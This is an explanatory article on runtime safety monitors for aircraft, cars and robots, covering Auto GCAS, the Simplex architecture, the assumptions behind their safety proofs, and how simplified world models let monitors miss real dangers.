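# Safety Monitors Built on Simplified World Models and the Failures They Miss

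## How a fast safety check works and why it simplifies the world

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is software on American fighter aircraft that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. It is a safety monitor, a component that watches a system or its proposed actions and allows, changes or stops them. Cars, robots, drones and software agents have monitors too, and many must respond within milliseconds or seconds. That is too little time for any computer to work out everything that might happen next, so a monitor predicts with a simplified world model, a reduced description of the system and its surroundings. As a result, it can miss a danger that depends on something the model leaves out.

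The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in 2014 to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, usually because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious from the force of a tight turn. A warning does little to help an unconscious pilot, so the system has to fly the aircraft itself.

*Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) describes how the software checks for a collision. Twelve times a second, it computes the path the aircraft would follow if the autopilot began a recovery at that moment. In every recovery, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) until the aircraft is clear. Another routine reads a stored map of ground elevations and reduces the nearby terrain to a two-dimensional profile, which Air & Space Forces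 Magazine describes as a profile of the highest points. The software then compares the recovery path with this profile. The autopilot does nothing if the path clears the ground with a margin, and starts the recovery if the path touches it. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre at any time, according to *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012).

The software predicts only its own recovery, and it takes over just before that recovery would stop working. The designers therefore don't have to model what the pilot intends, which would be much harder than modelling a pull-up.

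Timing the intervention is difficult. In flight tests in 1997, test pilots triggered recoveries at lower and lower altitudes and rated their anxiety after each one. From those ratings, engineers set the earliest acceptable intervention at 1.5 seconds before the last moment when recovery would still work. An alert F-16 pilot would consider anything earlier a nuisance, so the system has to act within those 1.5 seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2016 incident in which a student pilot's F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS pulled it out. The aircraft fell at an average of more than 900 feet per second, or at least 75 feet between one check and the next.

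The margin above the ground also has to cover the time the monitor spends computing. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details* describes an open-source version for small aircraft whose margin accounts for four uncertainties: the aircraft's position, the accuracy of the predicted recovery, the accuracy of the terrain map, and the altitude the aircraft loses during the computation. Together they add up to a couple of hundred feet.

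Auto GCAS is a collision avoidance system, but avoiding collisions is only its third design priority, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains that pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, which leaves them unprotected. The requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list for Auto GCAS therefore forbid a recovery during landing, during aerial refuelling, or when a supporting subsystem has failed.

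### The Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance keeps an unverified controller safe during operation by checking its commands and overriding them when needed. Auto GCAS does this with the pilot as the unverified controller, and it follows the most common design, the Simplex architecture.

A Simplex system has an advanced controller that does the useful work but that nobody has fully verified. It might be a neural network, a large body of control software or a person. A backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking to a stop. A monitor tracks the machine's state, and a switch connects one of the two controllers to the machine.

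In each control cycle, the advanced controller issues a command. The monitor predicts the state the command would lead to and tests whether that state is recoverable, meaning that the backup controller could still keep the system safe from there. If it is, the switch lets the command through unchanged. Otherwise, the switch gives control to the backup controller while recovery is still possible.

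The check has to test whether the system can still recover, because a test for collisions would come too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash.

There are two ways to run the test. Engineers can compute a region of recoverable states in advance and store it. The check at runtime then takes very little computation, but computing the region becomes intractable for complicated systems. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre in every cycle, as Auto GCAS does. Simulation works better in changing surroundings because the software only needs new inputs, but the predictions get less accurate the further ahead they reach.

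Designers also have to decide when to return control to the advanced controller. Some systems do so as soon as the test succeeds again. Others continue the backup manoeuvre until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, continues it until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed Simplex in the 1990s to upgrade the control software of running systems without putting those systems at risk if the new version failed. Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* argued more generally that a simple, well-understood controller can limit the damage a complex one does. Work on Auto GCAS began earlier (Fabara, writing in 2012, said the partnership behind it was more than 25 years old), but Hobbs and colleagues still classify the result as a Simplex design. The roles of pilot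 and software can also be reversed. Castrejon (2023), in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, describes two test aircraft that fly experimental autonomy software within reduced limits, with a human pilot taking over if the software exceeds them.

Engineers can retrain or replace the advanced controller without repeating the safety argument, because the argument doesn't require them to prove anything about that controller. But they have no second line of defence against a bad forecast, because the argument depends on the monitor's model being right about the machine and its surroundings.

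Switching is abrupt and can also be jittery. In *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) describe how an advanced controller can repeatedly push the system to the edge of the safe region, lose control to the backup, and get it back. They call this chattering, and in a real machine it can wear out actuators and annoy passengers.

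The main alternative adjusts the advanced controller's command instead of replacing it. In every cycle, active set invariance filtering solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the original that keeps the system within its safe set. A car approaching a wall would slow gradually, whereas a simple switching design would brake hard at the last moment. The method needs more computing, as well as information about how each command changes the machine's motion. Its limits also come from a model of the machine, so it does not account for anything that model leaves out.

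### Previews

A preview shows a person or a checking program the predicted outcome of a plan before anyone carries it out. Suplisson, citing a survey of collision-avoidance methods by James Kuchar and Lee Yang, describes systems in which a pilot or air traffic controller proposes a trial manoeuvre and the software shows whether it would resolve the conflict. The person can then weigh things the software has no data on, such as the weather.

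A preview and a monitor may forecast in exactly the same way, but a monitor runs continuously and changes the action itself, while a preview runs once, before the action, and leaves the decision to whoever reads it. That person needs time to decide. Modern cockpit terrain warnings, which also rely on a person to respond, typically sound a caution about 60 seconds before impact and a warning at 30 seconds, compared with the second and a half in which Auto GCAS works. The longer lead time allows for judgement but makes forecasting much harder, because more can change in a minute than in a second.

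### What the models leave out

Most simplified models make some combination of the following cuts.

- Fewer physical variables. Suplisson's study of recoveries for tankers, transports and bombers treats the aircraft as a single moving point whose controls respond instantly. A real transport takes time to roll.
- Fixed parameters. In an example by Hess and colleagues, a vehicle approaching an obstacle can always brake at 5 metres per second squared. From 20 metres per second it stops in 40 metres. On ice it would need far more, and the calculation would still give 40.
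- A frozen environment, in which everything outside the monitored system stays as it was when last observed. Much of the terrain data suited to Auto GCAS comes from a Space Shuttle flight in February 2000. A radio mast from 2010 is not in that survey.
- Constant velocity, the assumption that each moving object keeps its present speed and direction. The simplest forecast of an aircraft's position extends its current velocity in a straight line. If the aircraft has just begun to turn, the forecast is already going wrong.
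- A short time horizon, meaning that the check looks only a little way into the future. An Auto GCAS recovery lasts less than ten seconds, which suits a fighter that climbs steeply. A loaded transport might have to start climbing miles before a mountain, and a ten-second forecast would pick up the mountain too late.
- Other agents that do not react. If a model assumes that drivers on a busy motorway will neither slow down nor open a gap, it may find no safe way to merge. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, recall prototype self-driving cars that gave up on merging and settled for the off-ramp. They use the story to illustrate excessive caution, but the same assumption can also fail dangerously, when a driver speeds up to close a gap that the model had kept open.

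### Errors in one direction or both

A simplification is dangerous when it can make the real system look safer than it is. A conservative simplification avoids this by including every behaviour the real system can show, and usually some that it can't. For example, a model might assume that a car's brakes are always as weak as they will ever be on any road the car uses. The monitor will then sometimes stop the car too early, but the brakes will never perform worse than the model predicts. A nominal simplification describes typical behaviour, such as average braking on a dry road. It can underestimate or overestimate the real braking, and on a slippery road it overestimates it, so the monitor may stop the car too late.

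It is easy to make a model conservative by widening the range of behaviour it allows. Hsu and colleagues mention a deliberately trivial extreme, a model in which any state could come next. No observation could contradict this model, but a monitor built on it would never let anything move. The hard part is to include all the real behaviour without including so much else that the machine becomes useless. A model is also conservative only within the conditions it covers, so one that allows for winds of up to 40 knots is no longer conservative at 50 knots.

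Real monitors tend to mix conservative and nominal models. In the open-source system for small aircraft, the terrain model leans conservative because the software draws a circle of uncertainty around each predicted point and uses the highest ground inside it. The predicted recovery path is nominal because engineers fit it to recorded flights or simulator runs. The clearance margin is meant to absorb the error in that path, so someone has to measure the error to know whether the margin is large enough.

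In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a NASA system tuned for light aircraft by comparing its predicted escape path with the path of a simulated Cessna 172. The two paths agreed well in most conditions but diverged in left turns. This matters because the software never examines terrain outside the predicted path. In the simulations, left-turning escapes protected the aircraft in 96.61 percent of cases and right-turning escapes in 98.78 percent. One would expect less accurate predictions to make left turns less safe, but the difference is modest and probably has other causes too.

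A missed failure is a dangerous case that the monitor passes as safe, and a false alarm is a safe case that it blocks or interrupts. The two are easy to confuse when judging a monitor by its record, because a monitor that raises few alarms looks good. The table below uses invented numbers for 100,000 situations, of which 20 are truly dangerous.

| | Real danger | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor intervenes | 4 (correct rescue) | 1 (false alarm) |
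| Monitor does nothing | 16 (missed failure) | 99,979 (correct silence) |

In 100,000 situations, this monitor raises one false alarm and gives the right answer 99.98 percent of the time, but it misses four out of five dangers. Its users would see almost nothing wrong, because there was no danger in 99,979 of the 99,995 situations where it stayed silent. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be nearly as accurate. Only the share of real dangers caught reveals the problem, and estimating that share requires collecting or constructing enough dangerous cases. A monitor will produce this pattern if its world model leaves out some kind of danger altogether, such as moving obstacles in a model where everything stands still, because nothing in the model would trigger an alarm for that danger.

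Hook and colleagues measured missed failures and false alarms on separate data, and either result alone would give a misleading picture of the system. They tested for missed failures by simulating more than 60,000 randomly generated conditions, and the system protected the aircraft in 98.45 percent of them. They tested for false alarms by running the system on recorded tracks from more than 8,000 real flights. It would have intervened unnecessarily at least once in 34.05 percent of those flights, mostly near airports, where aircraft fly towards the ground on purpose.

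Whether a false alarm or a missed failure is worse depends on the job. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of lift doors, where a false alarm causes a delay of a few seconds but a missed person could be hurt. But in fighter jets, one pilot in a study of Auto GCAS suggested, a single unnecessary pull-up would be enough to make pilots turn the system off. It would then miss every danger, however good its model was. Accepting more false alarms to reduce missed failures therefore doesn't necessarily make a system safer.

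### When more detail makes a check worse

Replacing a crude model with a more detailed one sometimes helps, but the detailed model takes longer to compute. In the 2016 dive, the aircraft would have lost at least 450 feet during an extra half-second of calculation, which would also have used up a third of the 1.5-second window. To compensate, the designers would have to enlarge the safety margin, and the system would then intervene more often when the pilot was in no danger. A slower check can therefore raise more false alarms even when its predictions are more accurate.

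Hess and colleagues discuss Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a rigorous method that computes the largest possible set of safe states. The computing it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. On a grid with 100 values per variable, a model with two variables, such as position and speed, needs 10,000 points, while a model with six needs a trillion. Aircraft computers are also weaker than one might expect, because they have to tolerate vibration and radiation within tight limits on weight and power, and new safety software often has to run on old aircraft.

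Complicated checks are also harder to verify. Engineers can test one fixed pull-up across the whole range of speeds and attitudes before anyone relies on it, but a program that computes a new escape path for every situation has no short list of maneuvers to test. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots trusted the roll and pull-up partly because it matched their training. A more elaborate model is also not always more accurate. The FAA VAIL Project's guidance tells developers to hold back some of their flight data for verification, because a model can fit the flights used to build it very closely and still predict new ones badly. The project's documentation treats that check as critical to verifying the whole system.

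The crudest model is not necessarily the best. In her own research, Suplisson compared optimised escape paths for heavy aircraft with a set of five planned ones. In the same scenario, the optimised paths needed less control effort or could start later. However, Suplisson did not set out to show that they could be computed on board in real time, as a monitor requires.

Terrain maps show how much can depend on which areas are mapped in detail. According to Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*, every doubling of map resolution quadrupled the size of the database, and a map fine enough to be useful would have overwhelmed even military processors. But a coarse map forced the system to raise alarms early. The engineers therefore kept fine data for rugged country and used much coarser data for places like the plains of Kansas. Tech Briefs reports that this compressed the data 5,000 to 1, where 4 to 1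 had been standard. With finer data for the mountains, the software could wait until the last moment, and many of the false alarms went away.

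## What runtime assurance proofs guarantee and what they assume

The safety argument for a Simplex system is a short mathematical proof that the machine never reaches a harmful state, whatever its advanced controller does. The proof is about the monitor's model of the machine, so it applies to the real machine only as long as the machine does nothing that the model rules out.

### The switching rule and its proof

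The usual notation has x for the state of the machine (for a car driving towards a wall, its position and speed), u for the command it receives, and w for a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The model is a function f that gives the state at the next check:

next x = f(x, u, w), for some w in W

W is the set of disturbances the designers allow for. The proof has to hold for the worst disturbance in W, so the designers don't need to know how likely each one is. Hess and colleagues also use the disturbance to represent modeling errors, such as an error in the value of a physical parameter that engineers know only roughly.

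The recoverable set, R, contains the states from which the backup controller can keep the machine in harmless states forever, whichever disturbances from W occur. It is usually smaller than the set of states that are harmless right now, which Hobbs and colleagues call the constraint set. Their speeding car two feet from a wall, for example, is in the constraint set but not in R. It is also in an inevitable collision state, because no manoeuvre could prevent the crash. R also depends on what the backup controller can do. If it can only brake, fewer states are recoverable than if it can also swerve.

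At each check, the monitor computes every state the machine could pass through before the next check if it carried out u under any disturbance in W. It allows u only if all of those states are in R. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

The proof that this works is an induction over the checks:

1. The machine starts in R.
2. Suppose it is in R at some check. If the monitor allows u, the rule keeps the machine in R until the next check. If the monitor blocks u, the backup controller takes over from a recoverable state. Every state it then passes through is also recoverable, because the backup controller could simply carry on. Either way, the machine is in R at the next check.
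3. The machine is therefore in R at every check and at all times in between, and R contains no harmful states.

The proof holds for any u, but only if f and W are correct, the monitor has the correct current state, and the check finishes on time. In their analysis, Hess and colleagues assume exact knowledge of the state and of which states are harmful. For a car, this means assuming that its sensors never miss an obstacle.

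*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) includes a condition of this kind, called the validity domain, in its safety theorem for self-driving cars. The theorem holds only while the safety software operates within its stated limits. The design builds on a lidar (laser ranging) detector that is certain to find an obstacle at distance d only if the obstacle is at least kd + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm, so the guarantee doesn't cover a low object far ahead.

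### What happens when the model is wrong

Nobody knows f exactly for a real machine, so the monitor uses a simpler function, g. The proof holds for that machine only if the engineers know how far g can be from f.

Suppose they do know, and the real machine never strays more than e from the path that g predicts between one check and the next. They can then compute a recoverable set, R(e), as if the machine might end up anywhere within e of each prediction. If the real backup manoeuvre starts from any state in R(e), the next state is within e of the prediction, so the calculation already allowed for it, and it is in R(e) again. The same is true at every later step. Every state in R(e) is therefore truly recoverable, so R(e) lies inside R. A larger e makes R(e) smaller, so the monitor raises more false alarms but still catches every unrecoverable state.

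If the engineers use g without an error bound, the computed set is not guaranteed to lie inside R. It may leave out some recoverable states and include some unrecoverable ones. Including unrecoverable states invalidates step 2 of the proof, because the monitor can then allow a command that takes the machine out of R.

A car is driving towards a wall at 10 metres per second, with braking as the backup manoeuvre. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the braking strength. The monitor uses an assumed braking strength of 4 metres per second squared, so it calculates a stopping distance of 12.5 metres. The brakes deliver only 3, so the car needs 16.7 metres. When the car is between 16.7 and 12.5 metres from the wall, the monitor wrongly reports that it can still stop in time.

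The table shows what happens if the car keeps its speed until the monitor intervenes.

| Braking the monitor assumes | Where it starts to brake | Result if the brakes deliver 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 12.5 m from the wall | Hits the wall at 5 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 16.7 m | Stops at the wall |
| 2.5 m/s² | 20 m | Stops 3.3 m short |

The car takes about 0.4 seconds to cross the 4.2 metres wrongly treated as safe. Checking more often doesn't help, because every check uses the same wrong number. That distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 20 metres per second it is nearly 17 metres.

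### Where an error bound comes from

Braking strength is a parameter of the car model. The engineers know that it varies, so they can measure it and use the lowest value. A variable missing from the model is harder to handle. Suppose the brakes get weaker as the pads heat up, but the model leaves out temperature. The engineers measure a hundred stops with cool pads, find braking between 3.8 and 4.2, and take 3.8 as the worst case. At the bottom of a long descent, the pads are hot and the brakes deliver only 3, so the bound is false. Another thousand stops with cool pads would have made the engineers more confident in the bound without revealing the error.

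A wide enough bound can cover some missing variables. If the engineers had tested hot pads, their lowest value would have been 3, and the model would have worked without a temperature variable. But somebody has to suspect that temperature matters before they test for it. A bound on braking strength also doesn't help with omissions unrelated to the brakes, such as another car pulling in ahead.

Reachset conformance is a systematic way to get bounds from measurements. Engineers start with an ordinary model, add uncertain terms to it, and compute the whole set of outputs it could produce at each moment. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) defines a model as conformant if every measurement from a series of tests lies inside that set. The fitting procedure looks for the smallest set that contains all the measurements. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), conformance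 is necessary and sufficient for transferring a safety property from the model to the machine. But engineers can check conformance only on the samples they have.

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried this on a car brake on a test bench. They ran eight tests with different combinations of heat, water and corrosion, all of which change the friction between pad and disc. A single conventional model fitted to six of the tests together predicted brake pressure with a mean squared error roughly 8 to 17 times that of models fitted to single tests. A conformant model fitted to the same six tests also contained the measurements from the other two. This result is encouraging, but the test was not a hard one, because the two held-out runs were both dry and close to conditions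 among the six.

The method comes with a formula for how far to trust it. If engineers fit p parameters to n tests, the expected probability that a new test stays inside the predicted sets is at least

1 − p/(n + 1)

With six parameters, the guarantee is 99 percent after 599 tests but 14 percent after six. Lützow and colleagues say that their eight tests demonstrate the workflow and that a useful guarantee would need considerably more.

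The formula also assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the recorded ones, roughly meaning that it could have come from the same shuffled set. All eight brake tests used the same pressure command, so the guarantee would not extend to a driver who pumps the pedal. The guarantee also lapses when engineers change the design. Until they collect new measurements, they can widen the uncertainty by judgement, but they have no statistical guarantee. The problem of the missing variable remains, because a car with hot pads is not exchangeable with tests run on cool ones.

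### Black-Box Simplex

The classical Simplex proof needs a backup controller that engineers have verified in advance, and there is no direct way to build one for machines with nonlinear dynamics. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. Neither the main controller nor the backup has to be verified, or even correct, because the monitor checks a specific plan at every step.

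1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller builds a sequence of commands that starts with the proposed one and ends with something the machine can do forever, such as standing still.
3. The monitor predicts the outcome of the whole sequence. If the model has no uncertainty, it runs a simulation. Otherwise it computes all the states the machine could reach.
4. If the sequence is safe throughout, the monitor stores it in place of the old one, and the machine carries out the first command. If the sequence is unsafe or the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next command from the sequence already in storage.

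Mehmood and colleagues prove two theorems. The safety theorem assumes that a safe sequence is in storage at the start and that the monitor accepts only sequences that stay safe forever. Under these assumptions, the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers output. The proof uses the same kind of induction as before. The monitor only replaces a safe sequence with another safe one, so the stored sequence is always safe.

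A monitor that rejected every proposal would satisfy this theorem but be useless, so they also prove a transparency theorem. Under this second theorem, the machine always carries out the advanced controller's command if the advanced controller proposes only recoverable commands, the backup controller finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence.

In one simulated test of the design, 12 robots crossed a circle at the same time. The monitor rejected the proposed commands ten times, and no two robots came closer than 1.724 units, where the required minimum was 1.7. In a seven-robot version with uncertain positions or disturbances, computing the reachable states took about 2 milliseconds.

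The other case study used F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The backup controller consisted of neural networks that compress ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu was a poor fit because most analysis of it has involved only two aircraft, and because it assumes an aircraft starts turning at once, whereas an F-16 has to roll first. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Under Black-Box Simplex, with the separation limit set at 1,500 feet, the closest pass was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with 15.

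The networks' mistake about turning did no harm because the monitor checked every plan on a 16-variable aircraft model that includes the roll. A mistake in the monitor's own model would be much more serious, and these simulations could not reveal one because the same model both checked the plans and simulated the aircraft. If a real aircraft had come a foot closer than predicted in the 15-aircraft case, it would have broken the 1,500-foot limit, though it would still have been far from a near collision.

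Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires an accurate model, but they don't consider this overly burdensome because conventional control theory requires one too. That's a fair comparison, though a stored plan has the added weakness of being a fixed list of commands, so it can't correct for drift as a backup controller can by measuring the state at every step. This is why the range of possible positions widens over time in their calculations with uncertain velocities.

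### Context-dependent safe regions on a real robot

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a Simplex monitor on its own model, then on a more realistic simulator, then on a real robot. The robot, built for jobs such as delivering parcels along pavements, has to stay within one metre of its path. The monitor's model has two variables, the robot's sideways distance from the path and its heading error, with the path's curvature as a parameter.

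A recoverable set that works for every possible curvature is small, so a monitor that uses it intervenes often. Jäger and colleagues divide the range of curvatures into narrow bins and compute a separate recoverable set for each bin in advance, which takes about 100 minutes per backup controller. While the robot drives, the monitor estimates which curvatures lie ahead and requires the robot to be in the recoverable sets for those bins only, so on a gentle left-hand bend it doesn't have to allow for a sharp right-hand one. Each decision takes 0.028 milliseconds on average, within a 50-millisecond control cycle.

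The software estimates curvature by fitting a circle to nearby points on the path. If it uses many points, it can underestimate a sharp bend and miss a danger, but if it uses few, noise sets off false alarms. Jäger and colleagues used many points on the real robot.

To test the monitor, the researchers reversed the advanced controller's steering. They first ran 4,000 simulations with the same equations the monitor uses. Predicting one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path. They then added wheel slip and sensor noise in a more realistic simulator, and finally used the real robot. The table gives the largest deviation on circular paths across all configurations tested.

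| Steps predicted ahead | Simulator with wheel slip | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The real robot ended up more than 11 metres from its path, when it was supposed to stay within one metre, using a one-step forecast that had worked in 4,000 simulations. A ten-step forecast looked sufficient in the simulator, but the real robot still broke the limit when the monitor could choose between two backup controllers. Only the 15-step forecast kept the robot within the limit in every configuration.

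The proof covers curvature because the model includes it, but it does not cover wheel slip, motor delays or acceleration limits, which the model leaves out. The model treats speed and rate of turn as commands that take effect at once. When the backup controller takes over from reversed steering, the robot in the model therefore turns back immediately, while the real robot keeps turning the wrong way for a moment.

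A longer forecast makes the monitor intervene earlier, which leaves a margin for these errors but doesn't correct them. The right length came from trial and error on one robot, and Jäger and colleagues suggest including slip, delay and acceleration limits in the offline verification instead. With a 15-step forecast, the monitor intervened 70 times on the real robot without a violation. This is decent evidence, but if the interventions were independent, it would still be compatible with a failure rate of around 4 percent per intervention.

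### Checking the model while the machine runs

A safety proof applies only while the machine behaves as the model allows, and ModelPlex is a method for checking this during operation. It derives a formula from a model that engineers have already proved safe, and a computer evaluates the formula as the machine runs. The formula tests whether the model could have produced the second of two successive measurements from the first. If so, the safety proof still applies, and if not, a fallback controller takes over. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the main difference from Simplex monitors is that ModelPlex checks compliance with the whole model, including the physics, as well as the controller's decisions.

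Suppose the monitor in the car with weak brakes measures speed ten times a second, and its model assumes the brakes deliver 4 metres per second squared. Each reading during braking should then be 0.4 metres per second lower than the last, so a drop of only 0.3 doesn't fit the model.

Real sensors are noisy, which makes the comparison harder. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends ModelPlex to sensors that can be wrong by up to a known amount. In the paper's example, an aircraft measures an intruder's speed, which the model assumes is constant. The true speed is 0.5 and the sensor can be off by 0.1 either way, so two readings of the same speed can differ by 0.2. A monitor that compares only neighbouring readings has to accept any change up to that size. It catches a sudden jump but can miss a slow drift, because each change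 is small enough to accept. By the paper's formula, a drift of up to 2.0 could go undetected over nine steps, which is four times the intruder's true speed.

Their remedy is to keep a running range for the true value and narrow it with each new reading. A slow drift then eventually produces a reading outside the range. The method assumes that the sensor's error never exceeds its stated limit, so a separate check has to catch a broken sensor.

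Reachset conformance considers each moment separately, so it can also overlook a mismatch that builds up over several measurements. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, give the example of a pendulum that a single disturbance shifts to the left or right, so that the next two readings must be on the same side. Checking each reading separately would accept left followed by right, since both positions are possible. The stricter standard, trace conformance, requires the model to reproduce the whole sequence. Their method can fit the uncertainty to either standard. In tests on two simulated systems and an industrial robot, the fitted models covered unseen behaviour more reliably than models from simpler methods, with predicted sets of similar or smaller size.

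A check can also be too strict to use. In the 2019 overview, monitors derived from a textbook model of a bouncing ball reject the motion of a real ball, even with an allowance for uncertainty. Jäger's delivery robot would probably have the same problem. A model without wheel slip would predict the robot's motion wrongly on many ordinary bends, so the alarm would go off constantly. The alarm would be correct, since the proof doesn't apply to the robot, but engineers would have to improve the model before they could use the monitor.

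### When detection comes too late

Detecting a mismatch is useful only if the machine is still in the true recoverable set when the alarm goes off. Software that detects an error can often stop and try something else, but a moving machine can't go back to where it was before the error.

Mitsch and Platzer prove recovery for two cases. In the first, the controller proposes a bad command. The monitor can block it before it has any physical effect, and the fallback keeps the machine safe. In the second, the physics departs from the model, and the monitor can detect this only afterwards, from measurements. For this case, they prove that the fallback would have kept the machine safe if it had acted from the last state that still matched the model. They also assume that the machine follows the model once the fallback is in control.

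The car with weak brakes fails on both counts. Suppose its speed sensor is perfect. The car approaches the wall at a steady 10 metres per second, exactly as the model predicts, so there is nothing to detect until the monitor applies the brakes 12.5 metres from the wall. A tenth of a second later, the speed is 9.7 metres per second instead of the predicted 9.6, and the alarm goes off. Detection is fast, but by then the car is about half a second past the last point where it could have stopped. The alarm can't trigger anything useful either, because the fallback is to brake and the car is already braking as hard as it can.

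Gentler braking earlier in the journey would not have revealed the fault, because a car whose brakes can deliver at most 3 metres per second squared behaves just like one that can deliver 4 until the driver asks for more than 3. Many of the limits that backup manoeuvres depend on stay hidden in the same way, because the machine reaches them only in an emergency.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes the general problem, which is that a single error in a shared model can invalidate both the decision to permit an action and the fallback meant to rescue it. A fallback is more likely to work if it doesn't rely on the same model. In the intruder example, a drift in the other aircraft's speed can show up while it is still far away. The response is a turn, which doesn't depend on the intruder's speed being constant the way the original forecast did. The turn may still need a wider margin, but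 there is time to choose one.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify a response and a deadline for every assumption they monitor. For the car, the deadline is 16.7 metres from the wall, and no measurement taken before the brakes go on could meet it. Specifying this during design would at least show that the monitor needs a lower braking figure or a separate brake test. The paper also recommends watching for gradual signs of trouble, such as a safety filter that intervenes increasingly often, which can reveal wear over weeks and leave plenty of time to take the machine out of service.

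Statistical failure detectors don't remove the need for such deadlines. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) discusses SAFE, which looks for signs of failure inside a robot's learned control model. SAFE's calibration limits how often it raises an alarm during successful runs, if future runs resemble the recorded ones. It doesn't guarantee that SAFE will catch a failure, or that it will do so while the robot can still respond.

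## Forecasts that freeze the surroundings, extend straight lines or stop early

The car with weak brakes hit the wall because its monitor used an inaccurate model of the car. A monitor with a perfect model of its own machine can still let it get into an unavoidable collision if it mispredicts what everything else will do. Unlike walls, people, bicycles and other robots move, so the monitor has to forecast where they will go, and its designers have to decide how far ahead to forecast.

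Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, listed three things a robot should consider when it decides how to move:

1. its own dynamics, meaning how quickly it can change speed and direction
2. the future behaviour of the objects around it
3. an unlimited time horizon, or at least one that lasts until the robot reaches a safe goal

A robot that neglects any of these may drive into a state it can't escape from. Fraichard assumed that the robot knows how every object will move, reasoning that a criterion that matters even then should also matter when the robot knows less. The criteria therefore test how a check uses its forecast, and a check that meets all three can still fail because the forecast was wrong.

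### A robot and an object on one line

Suppose a robot is moving along a line at speed v, can accelerate or brake at up to a, and has an object ahead of it. If the object is fixed, the robot needs a gap of at least

v²/(2a)

which is the same stopping distance as in the example of the car and the wall.

If the object is approaching at speed w, stopping is not enough. The robot has to brake to a halt and then reverse until it is backing away as fast as the object approaches. The gap closes at v + w at first, and the robot can reduce that closing speed by a every second. It takes (v + w)/a seconds to bring the closing speed to zero, at an average closing speed of (v + w)/2, so the robot needs a gap of at least

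(v + w)²/(2a)

Suppose a robot moving at 2 metres per second can brake or reverse at 1 metre per second squared, and an object is approaching at 1 metre per second. The first formula gives 2 metres and the second gives 4.5 metres. The table compares three checks, one of which forecasts the object's motion correctly but ends its forecast after 2 seconds, the time the robot takes to stop.

| Gap | Object frozen (needs 2 m) | Object moving, 2-second horizon (needs 4 m) | Object moving, no time limit (needs 4.5 m) | What happens if the robot brakes and reverses as hard as it can |
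|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | Passes | Fails | Fails | Collision after 1.3 s, with the robot still moving forward at 0.7 m/s |
| 4.2 m | Passes | Passes | Fails | Collision after 2.2 s, just after the robot starts to reverse |
| 5 m | Passes | Passes | Passes | No collision |

At 3 metres, the frozen model classifies the state as safe by a margin of one metre, although nothing the robot does on its line can prevent the collision. At 4.2 metres, the forecast of the object is perfect, but the check still misses the collision because it happens 0.2 seconds after the period the check covers.

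A 3-second horizon would be enough here, but no fixed horizon is enough in general. Fraichard's formula assumes that the robot can reverse at least as fast as the object approaches. If the robot could only reverse at 0.9 metres per second, the object would slowly catch up and hit it after about 8 seconds from a 5-metre gap, about 18 seconds from a 6-metre gap, and even later from a larger one.

Some robots don't need all three criteria. A very slow robot can ignore its own dynamics, because it stops almost at once. If nothing else moves, a robot only has to look as far ahead as its stopping time, because it stays safe once it has stopped. That is why the braking check for the wall worked once the braking figure was right.

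### Inevitable collision states

A robot is in an inevitable collision state if every motion it could make eventually ends in a collision. Fraichard and Hajime Asama developed the concept, which meets all three criteria by definition. It covers only motions the robot can physically carry out, requires a forecast of the other objects, and sets no time limit. If the forecast is right, a robot that stays out of these states always has a way to avoid collisions forever.

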